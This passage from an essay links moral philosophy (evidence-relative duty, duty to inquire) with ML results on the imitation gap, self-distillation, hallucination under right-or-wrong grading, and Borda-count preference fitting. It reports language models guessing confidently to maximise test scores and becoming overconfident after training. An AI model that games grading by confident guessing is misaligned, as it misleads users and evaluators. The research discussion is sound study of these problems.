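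The tests were small grid versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent intervenes. In the simplest version, the agent can divert the trolley towards one bystander. A utilitarian theory counts everyone who is harmed, while a rule-based theory counts only people the agent harms itself. Under Nash voting, the theory the designers had more confidence in always won, however many people the trolley threatened, because both theories used all their votes every time. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row, the theories sometimes saved votes for the second, and the number of people at risk began to matter. Under variance voting, that number mattered even with one trolley.

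Another version offered a compromise. With ten people on the main track, the scores are as follows.

| | Utilitarian score | Rule-based score | Average if equally confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a large man onto the track | −1 | −4 | −2.5 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −5 |

Under each theory, diverting the trolley is only slightly worse than the best option. Nash voting essentially never chose it, while variance voting chose it when the designers' confidence was split fairly evenly between the theories. An agent that followed only the more probable theory would never choose it either, just as an agent that acted only on the miners' more probable location would never leave both shafts open.

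Variance voting has its own flaw, which is that its decision can depend on an action neither theory would ever choose. When Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that would harm a huge number of people, the agent often switched from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. If the trolley threatens five people and that decision is considered alone, variance voting without the doomsday action diverts the trolley when the designers' confidence in utilitarianism is above 50%. With the doomsday action, their confidence must be above about 89%. Doomsday scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under the other theory, so rescaling shrinks utilitarianism's other preferences far more. Nash voting didn't have this problem. A theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that every fixed voting rule has some fault of this kind unless a single theory dictates the result.

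These experiments illustrate Hedden's objection about scales, because the same agent with the same theories behaves differently depending on how its designers make the theories comparable. The experiments are also very simple, with two theories, a handful of actions and scores the researchers made up.

The agents never receive evidence about which theory is correct, although Ecoffet and Lehman hope that future agents will revise their own confidence in moral theories. Until they do, the result about average rewards applies here too, so an agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness behaves exactly like one that is certain of a single blended theory. Ecoffet and Lehman note that variance voting also amounts to maximising one weighted sum of the theories' rewards once the scaling factors settle. In both cases the designers have turned their own moral uncertainty into a reward that the agent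 treats as certain.

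## What agents learn from targets that are uncertain to them

A reward that blends several moral theories at least gives the same act the same score every time. Many training targets are less consistent. Suppose the library trains its agent to copy a clerk who can track every van live and always picks the carrier that will deliver on time. The agent sees only prices and past records. On two days that look identical to the agent, the clerk correctly picks different carriers because she can see facts that the agent can't.

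Now suppose that the clerk sees only what the agent sees but sometimes clicks on the wrong carrier, or that two clerks disagree about whether speed matters more than cost. Here the targets themselves are noisy or disputed. The agent may be unable to tell these cases from each other or from the first clerk's, because in all three the same observation comes with different targets. But they need different remedies, since tracking data would let the agent reproduce the first clerk's choices exactly but wouldn't prevent careless clicks or settle a dispute over what the library should value.

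### How the scoring matters

What an agent learns from varying targets depends on how its trainers score it. Suppose the agent has to predict when a parcel will arrive, and 60% of parcels with the same record arrive after two days and 40% after ten.

- **Squared error** penalises the agent by the square of the gap between its prediction and the actual number of days. The agent does best by predicting the average, 5.2 days, although no parcel ever arrives then.
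- **Cross-entropy** applies when the agent gives a probability for each day. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the day the parcel arrived. The agent does best by giving the true probabilities, 60% and 40%.
- **Reward** might be one point for naming the right day. The agent does best by always saying two days.

Only the last answer depends on the penalties for mistakes. If the library takes off five points whenever the agent promises two days and the parcel takes ten, the agent should always say ten, but the average and the probabilities stay the same.

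In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) apply the result about squared error to a model whose teacher has extra information. The model's best prediction of the teacher's chance of success is an average over everything the teacher might know. This always leaves some error that further training can't remove.

### The locked door

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, worked out what happens when a student copies a teacher who sees more than it does. They assume that trainers score the student by cross-entropy and that it can learn any policy based on its own observations. The best-scoring student then does the following:

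student's probability of doing a after observing o = teacher's probability of doing a, averaged over all the situations that look like o

They call this *policy averaging*, and they call the resulting difference between the student's behaviour and the teacher's the *imitation gap*.

In the main example, an agent faces several doors. Door 1 is locked, and opening it with the right code earns 1. The code never changes, but nobody tells the agent what it is. The other doors are unlocked. One of them, chosen at random each time, is worth 2, and the rest are worth −2. With four doors, the rewards are as follows.

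| | Good door is 2 | Good door is 3 | Good door is 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock door 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Open door 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | −2/3 |
| Open door 3 | −2 | 2 | −2 | −2/3 |
| Open door 4 | −2 | −2 | 2 | −2/3 |

An agent that doesn't know which door is good should learn the code and open door 1. The teacher knows, so it goes straight to the good door. Every round looks the same to the student, and the teacher opens doors 2, 3 and 4 equally often, so the student learns to open each of them a third of the time and never to open door 1. Its expected reward is (2 − 2 − 2) ÷ 3, or −2/3. With N doors, the expected reward is −2(N − 3) ÷ (N − 1), which approaches −2 as N grows.

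Weihs and colleagues don't mention Jackson's drug case, but their example has the same structure. Door 1 corresponds to drug A because it is never the best choice given the facts but is clearly the best given the agent's evidence. The teacher always does what it ought to do given the facts, but a student that perfectly copies the teacher does badly.

In a second example, the goal is at one end of a corridor and the agent starts in the middle, able to see only a short distance. A sensible agent would walk to one end and turn back if the goal isn't there. The teacher knows where the goal is, so it heads left in half of the runs and right in the other half. The student copies the teacher without knowing where the goal is, so at every step until an end comes into view, it goes left or right at random instead of continuing in one direction.

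### Better-informed teachers and worse students

Weihs and colleagues tested the door task with 15 training methods, which they grouped into five types.

| Training method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation alone | −0.59 |
| Imitation combined with reward | −0.17 |
| Recorded demonstrations, with or without reward | −0.09 |
| Reward alone | 0 |
| ADVISOR | 1 |

Imitation alone produced a score close to −2/3, the value the theory predicts for four doors. A wrong code earns nothing, so an agent that learns to avoid the unlocked doors but never finds the code scores 0.

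ADVISOR, their own method, trains an extra copy of the student only to imitate the teacher. Where that copy closely reproduces the teacher's choices, the student learns mostly by imitation, and elsewhere it learns mostly from rewards. This probably explains why ADVISOR succeeds with the doors. The teacher can advise the student in any situation, presumably including in front of the keypad, and a code that never changes is easy to copy. The student can't easily copy the choice of door, so it has to learn that from rewards.

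They also tested how much the teacher's extra knowledge matters, using a two-dimensional version of the corridor. Students learned a nearly optimal policy from teachers who could see exactly as far as they could. When the teacher could see even slightly further, the students did much worse, though those with the largest gap in vision didn't always do worst.

ADVISOR's advantage was smaller in realistic simulated homes. Agents trained with it reached a given point 88% of the time, compared with 79% for reward alone and 77% for imitation alone. Reward alone did slightly better at finding a named object, succeeding 32% of the time compared with ADVISOR's 30%.

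But rewards aren't always available. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, give the example of a robot that learns to pick fruit by imitating people. People judge ripeness partly by touch, which the robot lacks. When the robot is unsure about a fruit, it would do better to turn it round and look at the other side, but the people never demonstrate this.

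The test problem has two doors, one hiding gold, with a reward of 10, and the other a tiger, with a reward of −100. The agent can listen for the tiger, which has a reward of −1. The teacher knows where the tiger is and never listens, so an agent that imitates it doesn't learn to listen and opens a door at random. If listening always reveals where the tiger is and later rewards count as much as immediate ones, the imitator's expected reward is −45, while an agent that listens first can get 9.

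Vuorio and colleagues' method uses the demonstrations only to infer what the teacher values. The designers then set how much the agent gains or loses by exploring, and the agent learns the best policy for its own limited information. When the designers made listening more attractive, the agent listened for longer and found the gold more often, but when they valued listening as highly as the gold, the agent never stopped listening. The method also assumes that the designers know which actions are safe to explore with, which is reasonable for listening at a door but hard to guarantee in a large environment.

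A simpler remedy is to penalise obvious mistakes. In *IGDrivSim*, Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues (2024) studied simulated cars that learn from records of human drivers but see less than those drivers did. For example, a car in fog that copies someone who drove in sunshine will go too fast, because that driver never had to slow down. Imitation alone produced unsafe driving. Adding a penalty for collisions and for leaving the road made the driving considerably safer, even though such a penalty is far from a full description of good driving.

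Trainers can also change the teacher. According to *RAIL* (2026), the imitation gap disappears if knowing what the teacher sees doesn't help predict its actions once you know what the student sees. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a way to achieve this by automatically hiding the teacher's private information while the teacher trains, so that it has to find behaviour the student can copy. But teachers with more information learn faster and perform better. *Racing the Clock* (2026) takes a similar approach with robots that search buildings for objects, and compares training by a planner that knows where everything is with training by one that has to search room by room.

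### Copying the right act and learning from results

The door example is an instance of a general contrast. Suppose a teacher always does what is best given the facts, and there is never a tie. Policy averaging then implies that

student's probability of doing a after observing o = probability, given o, that a is in fact the best act

An act that isn't the best in any state gets a probability of zero, however safe it is. But a student that learns from rewards comes to choose the act with the highest expected value, as the rescue agent did in its simulated floods, so it can choose a safe act that isn't the best in any state.

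An agent trained to copy the act that was in fact right therefore learns to gamble, whereas one rewarded for what in fact happened learns, on average, to act on its evidence. The facts determine the target in both cases, but a reward reflects how good or bad the chosen act was, while an example of the right act shows only which act was best.

The rescue agent shows how much this can matter. Suppose its teacher can see into the shafts and always blocks the one the miners are in. The figures are the average number of miners saved.

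| What the agent has heard | Probability that miners are in A | Copies the teacher | Does what the teacher would most probably do | Learns from miners saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| One knock | 80% | 6.8 | 8 | 9 |
| Two knocks | 94% | 8.9 | 9.4 | 9.4 |

An agent can do better than plain copying by always choosing the teacher's most probable act. But this means doing whatever is most likely to be right in fact, the rule Jackson argued against, and it fails here for the same reason. Because the teacher never leaves both shafts open, the agent never does either.

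Learning from rewards has this advantage only if the agent explores enough to discover what the safe act is worth. If the code for door 1 has four digits, 9,999 of the 10,000 possible codes earn no reward.

The frequencies in training also have to match those the agent will meet in use. Suppose door 2 was the good door in 80% of training rounds. Always opening it then earned an average of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, more than door 1 is worth, so the agent learned to open door 2 and ignore the code. If the good door is equally likely to be any of the three when the agent is in use, always opening door 2 earns an average of −2/3, the same as the imitator gets.

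Finally, the qualification "on average" matters. A lucky gamble earns 2, twice as much as the safe door. After one try, door 2 has a one in three chance of looking better than door 1. After three tries, the chance is about 4%. Training on too few examples can therefore reward lucky gambles.

### Copying a teacher that has seen the answer

Developers of language models often use a method called *self-distillation*, in which one model is both teacher and student. The teacher receives a question and extra help, such as the correct solution, while the student receives only the question. Training moves the student's word-by-word probabilities towards the teacher's.

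Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, examined how extra help affects a model's reasoning. They chose 100 maths problems that were hard for a model and counted words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" in its answers. Without help, the model got 30% of its answers right and used about 180 of these words per answer. When given the full solution, it got 98% right and used about nine.

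They then trained the model on 800 correct answers of one type or the other. The model had originally scored 55% on AIME24, a set of competition problems. Its score fell to 51% after training on answers written without help, and to 20% after training on answers written with the solution in view. The teacher that wrote the second set already had the solution and so had no reason for doubt, which meant its answers contained few examples of a model noticing a mistake and recovering.

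A student can also learn the teacher's stated confidence. Zhang and colleagues asked models to end each answer with a numerical confidence rating. Qwen3-8B answered 31% of a set of science questions correctly, with an average confidence of 90%. After a common form of self-distillation, it answered 49% correctly, with an average confidence of 97%.

Policy averaging doesn't correct this. If a teacher always has the answer and is therefore 99% confident each time, its average confidence is 99%, however hard the question is for the student. Zhang and colleagues instead replace the teacher's confidence with the proportion of the student's own attempts that were correct. This reduced average confidence in the science test to 38%, about 12 points too low.

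Their figures, though, show less overconfidence after self-distillation, not more. Confidence rose in every test, but accuracy rose by more, so the gap between them shrank by anywhere from less than one percentage point to about 46. The models were badly overconfident to begin with, and in seven of the eight comparisons their average confidence was still at least 30 points above their accuracy.

Sometimes the student could get the teacher's information by looking for it. In *Look Before You LEAP*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about small details in large pictures. The student gets the whole picture and a zoom tool. The teacher gets an enlarged view of the relevant part, so it never needs to zoom and never shows the student how. Students trained by four published methods agreed with false statements about pictures 14 to 28 percentage points more often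 than the original model. The original model used the zoom tool on every question, while the students used it on 7% to 59% of questions.

Dai and colleagues divide a student model's error into two parts. More training can reduce the error that comes from learning imperfectly, but only a better view can reduce the error that comes from being unable to distinguish cases the teacher answers differently. They therefore rewarded the student for zooming in on the right area, and trained it to zoom more readily on questions it tended to get wrong without zooming. For the smaller of their two models, average accuracy on six tests was 5.5 percentage points higher than with an earlier method, though the model still zoomed in 87% of the time.

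It is also unclear how much the teacher's extra information helps students. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two leading methods on coding, science, maths and software tool use. The reported improvements often didn't carry over to new problems and came largely from overfitting or reasoning habits the models already had.

### Grading and guessing

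Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call *hallucination*. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this to how developers train and test the models.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text and is scored by cross-entropy. Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained this way will make false statements even if everything in the text is true. A little-known person's birthday may appear only once, in an obituary, and nobody can work it out from a general pattern. They prove that in a simplified setting, a well-calibrated model's error rate on such facts will be at least about as high as the proportion that appeared exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appeared once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

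This resembles the imitation gap, although Kalai and colleagues don't describe it that way. The person who wrote the obituary knew the date. A model that learns to imitate such writers will give a definite date whether or not it has any information about it.

Later training could correct this, but tests of language models usually give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with even a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so the scores influence models even when nobody trains directly on the tests.

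A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. If the model's probability of being right is p, answering is worth p − L(1 − p), which is above zero only when

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

A penalty of 1 therefore sets a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 sets 75%, and a penalty of 9 sets 90%. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2 as the penalty for a 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) Under each scheme, "I don't know" is like drug A, because a correct answer would always have scored more.

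A model that guesses under right-or-wrong grading may be maximizing its expected score rather than misjudging its evidence. The fault is in the grading, which gives a disastrous error the same score as an honest admission of ignorance.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple way to reduce errors in leading models from late 2025. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice and said it didn't know when its two answers to a question disagreed.

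| | Right-or-wrong score, normal | Right-or-wrong score, with the check | Score with a penalty of 1, normal | Score with a penalty of 1, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's right-or-wrong score and raised every score that included a penalty. A developer who looked only at the usual right-or-wrong scores would reject the check.

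Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and decline to answer when it isn't. The models said "I don't know" more often when told that errors would be penalized, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to say "I don't know" every time.

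Other researchers have built such penalties into training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses the same three-way reward and suggests a penalty of 100 for medical diagnosis, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at about 99%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for "I don't know" directly controls the balance between answering more questions and making fewer errors.

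*KARL* (2026) found that a fixed penalty can push a model into answering "I don't know" to every question. The training method compares several of the model's attempts at the same question. If every attempt is "I don't know", they all get the same reward, so the model has nothing to learn from. Without exploring other answers, it stays stuck, even on questions it could have learned to answer.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models state with each answer the probability that it was right. They kept the usual reward for a right answer and added a penalty for the squared error of the stated probability. The average penalty is smallest when that probability matches how often the model is right, so a model that is right 70% of the time on some type of question does best by saying 70%. They found that right-or-wrong rewards alone tended to make models' confidence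 less reliable, and that adding the penalty made it more reliable without making the answers less accurate.

### Graders who disagree

For many tasks there is no answer key. Developers instead show people two responses and ask which is better, then fit a reward to their choices. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of response a beating response b depends on the difference between their rewards:

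p(a beats b) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

This assumes that all graders choose according to the same set of rewards. In practice, graders may differ in culture, circumstances or understanding of the instructions. Researchers call such differences *hidden context* when the model being trained has no information about them.

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what the method learns in that case. As *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) restates their theorem, with unlimited data the fitted rewards rank responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule. In its simplest form, a response's Borda count is the average number of alternatives that graders rank below it.

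| | Ranking by 60% of graders | Ranking by 40% of graders | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1st | 3rd | 1.2 |
| Cautious answer | 2nd | 1st | 1.4 |
| Refusal | 3rd | 2nd | 0.4 |

The cautious answer gets the highest reward, although 60% of graders like the direct answer best. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the rule's known faults. Without the refusal, the direct answer would have won by 60 to 40, so the result depends on a reply that no grader likes best. The cautious answer may well be a good compromise, but it won because of the trainers' fitting method, not because they decided to compromise.

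Real training only approximates this result. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that developers have comparisons for only a small fraction of possible responses and have to generalise from them.

Comparisons can also leave out how much is at stake. Suppose 51% of the library's graders care only about speed, the rest care only about cost, and everyone always picks the option they prefer. The fitted reward puts the express courier slightly ahead. But on the values given earlier, the courier is worth 5.1 on average and standard post 8. As in Jackson's cases, a ranking isn't enough to identify the sensible choice.

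*AllotNet* (2026), which is about dividing up humanitarian aid, warns that the Borda rule can rank an option first even if it harms a minority. If 90% of readers find it slightly convenient to have book titles printed on their parcels, and 10% would be in serious danger if anyone saw what they read, printing the titles wins. *AllotNet* tries to avoid this by learning several sets of values and weighting them according to what it can observe about each case.

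Trainers need to know why their graders disagree to choose a remedy, but the comparisons may not reveal the reason. If graders split evenly over a pair of responses, half may firmly prefer each one, or all may be indifferent and pick at random. The data look the same in both cases if each grader judges the pair only once. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that comparisons between two responses can't identify the mix of different types of grader, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) addresses the more basic question of when the data can show whether disagreement comes from lasting differences between people or from forcing them to choose between responses they consider equal.

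Asking the same graders again would help with the simple case above, since graders with firm preferences will repeat them. But it wouldn't show whether their preferences differ because they want different things or because some of them know more. If one grader has read a patient's allergy record and another hasn't, their disagreement is about the facts, and the better-informed grader is right. A model that can't see the record is in the same position as the student at the doors.

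### What training leaves open

Even consistent targets may fit several objectives. Vuorio and colleagues note that whole classes of rewards can explain the same demonstrations equally well. The teacher at the four doors would behave the same way if door 1 were worth 1, 0 or −100. A student could never learn from watching it whether the safe door is safe, much as Alice's robot couldn't learn from its training maps what she thought of lava.

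This matters most for actions the teacher had no reason to take. In a maze version of the tiger problem, Vuorio and colleagues' method learned to value the gold from demonstrations alone. But unless the designers supplied information about the cost of listening, the agent began by choosing a door at random.

Hidden facts can also make an agent infer the wrong objective. In another of Vuorio and colleagues' experiments, a teacher prefers a route with no penalty to one with a one-point penalty, but the penalty-free route is closed 90% of the time. A learner that doesn't allow for closures sees the teacher take the penalized route nine times out of ten and concludes that the teacher likes it. It then does worse than a learner that works out when the penalty-free route was open. The library's agent could make the same mistake if it saw clerks use an expensive courier throughout a postal strike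 it didn't know about.

An agent's good record in training is therefore limited evidence about its objective. Two agents might copy the clerks equally well, one because it has learned to value speed and the other because it has learned to value expensive couriers. Their choices will differ only when a cheap service is also the fastest.

### From what training produces to what an agent ought to do

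These results don't support evidence-relative duty, because an agent that acts on its evidence isn't necessarily doing what it ought to do. Agents learn to act on their evidence when trainers reward them for what actually happens, but gamble and do badly when trainers make them copy the act that was right in fact. Rewarding outcomes teaches agents to act on their evidence whichever outcomes the trainers reward. A fraudster could train an agent to pick victims, and it would learn to weigh the evidence about who is gullible just as carefully.

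The results also depend on a prior judgment about what counts as doing badly. The student at the doors can expect a reward of −2/3 when it could have had 1. That is doing badly if we measure success by expected reward, but the argument for using that measure has to come from elsewhere, such as Jackson's argument about the drugs. Similarly, trainers can set a model's confidence threshold to 50% or 90% by changing one number, but which threshold it ought to have depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

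Someone who thinks obligations follow the facts can accept every experiment described here. On this view, the agent ought to open whichever door is in fact worth 2. No method can train it to do so reliably, so its designers should train it with outcome rewards as the best available substitute. Graham takes much the same view of people who have to choose under risk.

One might reply that an agent can't have a duty to do something that no training could enable it to do. A policy can respond only to what the agent observes, and nothing the agent observes reveals which door is good. But if the good door is door 3, the agent can open door 3, though it doesn't know that this is the good door. Zimmerman would say that the agent can't intentionally open the good door, and that duty requires the ability to do so intentionally. His opponents would say that being able to open door 3 is enough. The two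 sides can agree about everything the agent has learned and still disagree about which kind of ability duty requires.

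## When an agent should find out more before acting

An agent that can't intentionally open the good door may still be able to find out which door that is. But if duty follows belief, it is hard to explain why the agent ought to find out. A doctor whose duty is to give whichever drug she thinks best can do that without reading the test results on her desk, so she seems free to stay ignorant. Prichard's requirement to think before acting solves only part of the problem, because a person can think hard about what she already believes without looking at anything new.

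In *The General Nature of What Is Right*, Ross says that a person with time to spare should ideally make the effort that would in fact produce the right result. Since he can't know which effort that is, he should make the one that seems most likely to succeed after as much consideration as he has time for. He should act only when time has almost run out or when he thinks further consideration wouldn't improve his judgement.

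This is sensible advice for a serious decision. But Ross's reason for waiting is that the person will probably get closer to the act that fits the facts, so this part of his belief-relative view relies on a fact-relative aim. The stopping point also depends on the person's opinion, so someone who wrongly thinks he has nothing to learn may stop at once. And the rule doesn't account for the time and effort of finding out more. Someone choosing between two similar umbrellas shouldn't keep comparing them until the rain starts.

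### Smith's objection

Smith (2014), in *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting*, argues that theories like Prichard's and Ross's have a "fatal flaw" because they can't require people to gather information when they should. She rejects two possible solutions, adding a separate duty to inquire and deriving that duty from the agent's other duties.

A separate duty to examine one's beliefs is hard to state well. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) notes that a duty to question all one's beliefs seems poor advice, while a duty to reflect to a reasonable degree is too vague to help. Smith adds that some versions of the duty have no rationale.

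Deriving the duty to find out more from another duty looks more promising. Pongiglione (2021), in *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know*, gives the example of a driver who should check that nobody is behind her car before she reverses. She ought to look because she ought not to run anyone over. This derivation works well if duty depends on the facts, since she then has a duty not to run over the person behind the car whether or not she looks. If duty depends on belief, she acquires that duty only by looking.

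In *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information*, Swenson (2016) quotes a case that Smith uses to show why this matters. Claire, a manager, has to lay off either Max or Mina. Justice is best served if she lays off whichever of them she believes is less productive. If she has no belief about that, the second-best solution is to lay off Max, the more recent employee. Claire can investigate before deciding. If she does, she will have a duty to lay off whoever she then believes is less productive. If she doesn't, she will have a duty to lay off Max. She knows she will do her duty in either case.

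Smith argues that the prospect of having a weightier duty to fulfil gives Claire no reason to investigate. She compares Claire to Devon, whose friends have asked him to look after a cat and a goldfish, though each friend can easily find someone else. A promise to look after the cat would be weightier, but that gives Devon no reason to make that promise rather than the other. Smith concludes that breaking a promise has negative value but keeping one has no positive value as such. She treats Claire's duties the same way. Whether or not Claire investigates, she will fulfil the duty she then has, so both options score zero and nothing requires her to investigate.

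Swenson accepts this conclusion about Devon but not about Claire. He compares an employer who pays a living wage with one who can't afford to and pays as close to it as she can. Both do what they ought to do, but the second case is regrettable because it falls short of an ideal. Laying off Max in ignorance is regrettable in the same way, whereas looking after the goldfish isn't. Claire should investigate because she will then come closer to the ideal.

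Lee-Stronach, in *Duty and Ignorance*, objects that Swenson never defines how close an act comes to an ideal, and that Swenson's account gives no answer if the investigation is only 99% reliable. The account also risks circularity, because Swenson treats an agent's duty to investigate as evidence of how to score the options. That may help explain a duty everyone already recognises, but it won't show whether a disputed duty exists.

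Lee-Stronach's own solution uses degrees of belief. Claire may have no settled belief about whether Max or Mina is less productive, yet still think the two possibilities are about equally likely. Laying off the right person scores 0 and laying off the wrong one scores −1. If she acts now, her expected score is about −0.5. If she first does an investigation that is 99% accurate, her expected score is about −0.01, so she ought to investigate.

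This works because the scores depend on which employee really is less productive, and Claire supplies only the probabilities. In Smith's version, Claire fulfils her duty by laying off the employee she *believes* is less productive. Someone who thinks duty follows belief can therefore explain a duty to inquire by saying, much as Sepielli does, that people ought, in light of their beliefs, to pursue what is in fact valuable.

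But Smith also wanted a theory to deal with people whose beliefs are false. If office gossip has made Claire completely certain that Mina is less productive, an investigation is worth nothing by Claire's own probabilities. The driver whose horoscope promised him a clear run likewise has no reason to look, given what he believes. If the evidence determines the probabilities instead, both ought to check. This is a clear advantage of the evidence-relative view, because people who are certain for bad reasons are often the ones who most need to find out more.

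### What information is worth

The *value of information* is how much better an agent can expect to do by learning something before it chooses:

value of information = expected value of the best choice after learning − expected value of the best choice now

The first term is an average over everything the agent might learn. The table applies this to the miners and to Jill's drugs, assuming the agent can find out for certain where the miners are or which drug is the cure.

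| | Best choice now | After learning | Value of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miners equally likely to be in either shaft | 9 lives | 10 lives | 1 life |
| Miners 94% likely to be in A | 9.4 lives | 10 lives | 0.6 lives |
| Miners 99% likely to be in A | 9.9 lives | 10 lives | 0.1 lives |
| Jill's three drugs | 80 points | 100 points | 20 points |

The robot in the off-switch game gained 4 by waiting for the same reason.

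Information has value only if it could change the agent's choice. Suppose Jill can order a test that is 99% accurate at identifying the cure. Giving the drug it indicates has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 10,000, or −1. She should therefore give drug A whatever the result, so the test has no value, even though it would leave her almost certain which drug is the cure. The test would be useful only if it were more than about 99.8% accurate.

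Pieces of information that are worthless alone can also be valuable together. After one microphone reading, the rescue agent should still leave both shafts open. But two readings agree 68% of the time, and when they do, blocking the shaft they indicate saves 9.4 miners on average. With two readings, the agent can therefore expect to save 9.28 miners, 0.28 more than with one reading or none. An agent that valued each reading separately would never take the first.

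If an agent handles information correctly and getting more has no drawbacks, the extra information never makes the expected result worse, because the agent can always act as it would have done without it. But inquiry usually has drawbacks. Suppose the rescuers can send someone to look for the miners, but the water may arrive before he gets back and drown all ten. If the chance of that is 10%, looking first saves nine miners on average, the same as leaving both shafts open now. If the chance is higher, they ought to leave both shafts open without looking. In Jill's case, even a perfect test isn't worth doing if the test itself kills more than about one patient in 500.

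An agent can have moral reasons not to investigate. Lee-Stronach imagines a manager who is deciding whom to lay off and could learn which employees are less productive only by violating their privacy. That violation counts against investigating, even if investigating would lead to a better decision.

These calculations partly answer Smith's complaint that a duty to inquire lacks detail or a rationale. An agent ought to inquire for as long as it can expect the results to be worth the effort, and then stop. When it can't estimate this precisely, a rough comparison of the stakes and the effort is often enough, as it is for the driver who looks behind her car.

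### When ignorance is a fault

A person can skip an inquiry he ought to have made and then act sensibly on what he believes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), John presses a button he thinks is a light switch. It starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. John might not know what the button does because he threw away the gym's instruction booklet without reading it, or ignored a warning sign above the button. Smith uses the term "benighting act" for an earlier act like these, which leaves a person unaware that what he does later is wrong.

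Most philosophers think that ignorance is at most a partial excuse if the person is to blame for it. But Ross thought that people who follow a mistaken conscience are to blame, if at all, only for earlier acts that blunted their moral sense. Applied to John, this view would make him no more to blame than a colleague who also threw away the booklet but never happened to press the button.

It is also unclear why John is to blame for throwing away the booklet. If people deserve blame only for what they know to be wrong, he is to blame for this act only if he knew at the time that he ought to read the booklet. If he didn't know, his blame must come from a still earlier blameworthy act that left him ignorant, and the same question arises about that act. Zimmerman and others accept that all blame must trace back to an act the person knew was wrong. They infer that much everyday blame is unjustified,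 because careless people rarely think they are doing wrong.

Most philosophers find this too lenient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. Alexander Guerrero thinks a person can be to blame if he knows his act may well be wrong. William FitzPatrick thinks ignorance can be a fault when it comes from laziness, arrogance or a lack of curiosity, even if the person doesn't see these as faults, as long as one could reasonably have expected him to do better.

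FitzPatrick's standard fits John well. Reading a sign takes a few seconds, and pressing an unknown button in a gym could hurt someone, so reasonable care would have removed his ignorance. The value of information helps determine what reasonable care involves, provided we measure it by the evidence available beforehand. By that measure, the sign was worth reading even if it turns out to be about the lighting. People can apply this test to a machine without deciding whether it can be lazy.

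Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo (2025), in *Ignorance as an excuse, formally*, start from the philosopher Rik Peels's division of ignorance into four kinds.

| Kind of ignorance | The person's attitude to something true | Does it excuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelieving | Believes it is false | Fully |
| Deep | Has no attitude, for example because it never occurred to them | Fully |
| Suspending | Has considered it and is undecided | Only in part |
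| Warrantless | Believes it but doesn't know it | Not fully |

In one of Peels's examples, a father gives his daughter a piece of chocolate that a maniac has poisoned. If he has no hint of this, he is blameless. But if he has heard on the news that someone is poisoning chocolate in the neighbourhood, and then notices that the bar is already open, he is reckless to give it to her, though less blameworthy than if he knew it was poisoned.

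The two cases also differ in Kubyshkina and colleagues' logic, in which a person is excusably ignorant of something if it is true but isn't true in any other situation he considers possible. A claim can also be neither true nor false in a situation, which is how the logic represents something that has never occurred to him. The logic covers only full excuses. It also shows how an announcement, such as the news report, can remove an excuse.

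This definition takes account of what a person fails to consider, but not why. The driver who trusts his horoscope believes there is no traffic, so he meets the formal condition just as the unsuspecting father does. The further conditions that Kubyshkina and colleagues presuppose concern what the person is ignorant of, such as his obligation or the consequences of his act, and not how carefully he looked. A full account of excuses would also need a standard of care. Without one, a model that never tests whether its surroundings are real could be excused merely because it is convinced they are simulated, and that conviction may not be enough.

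### Whether language models ask

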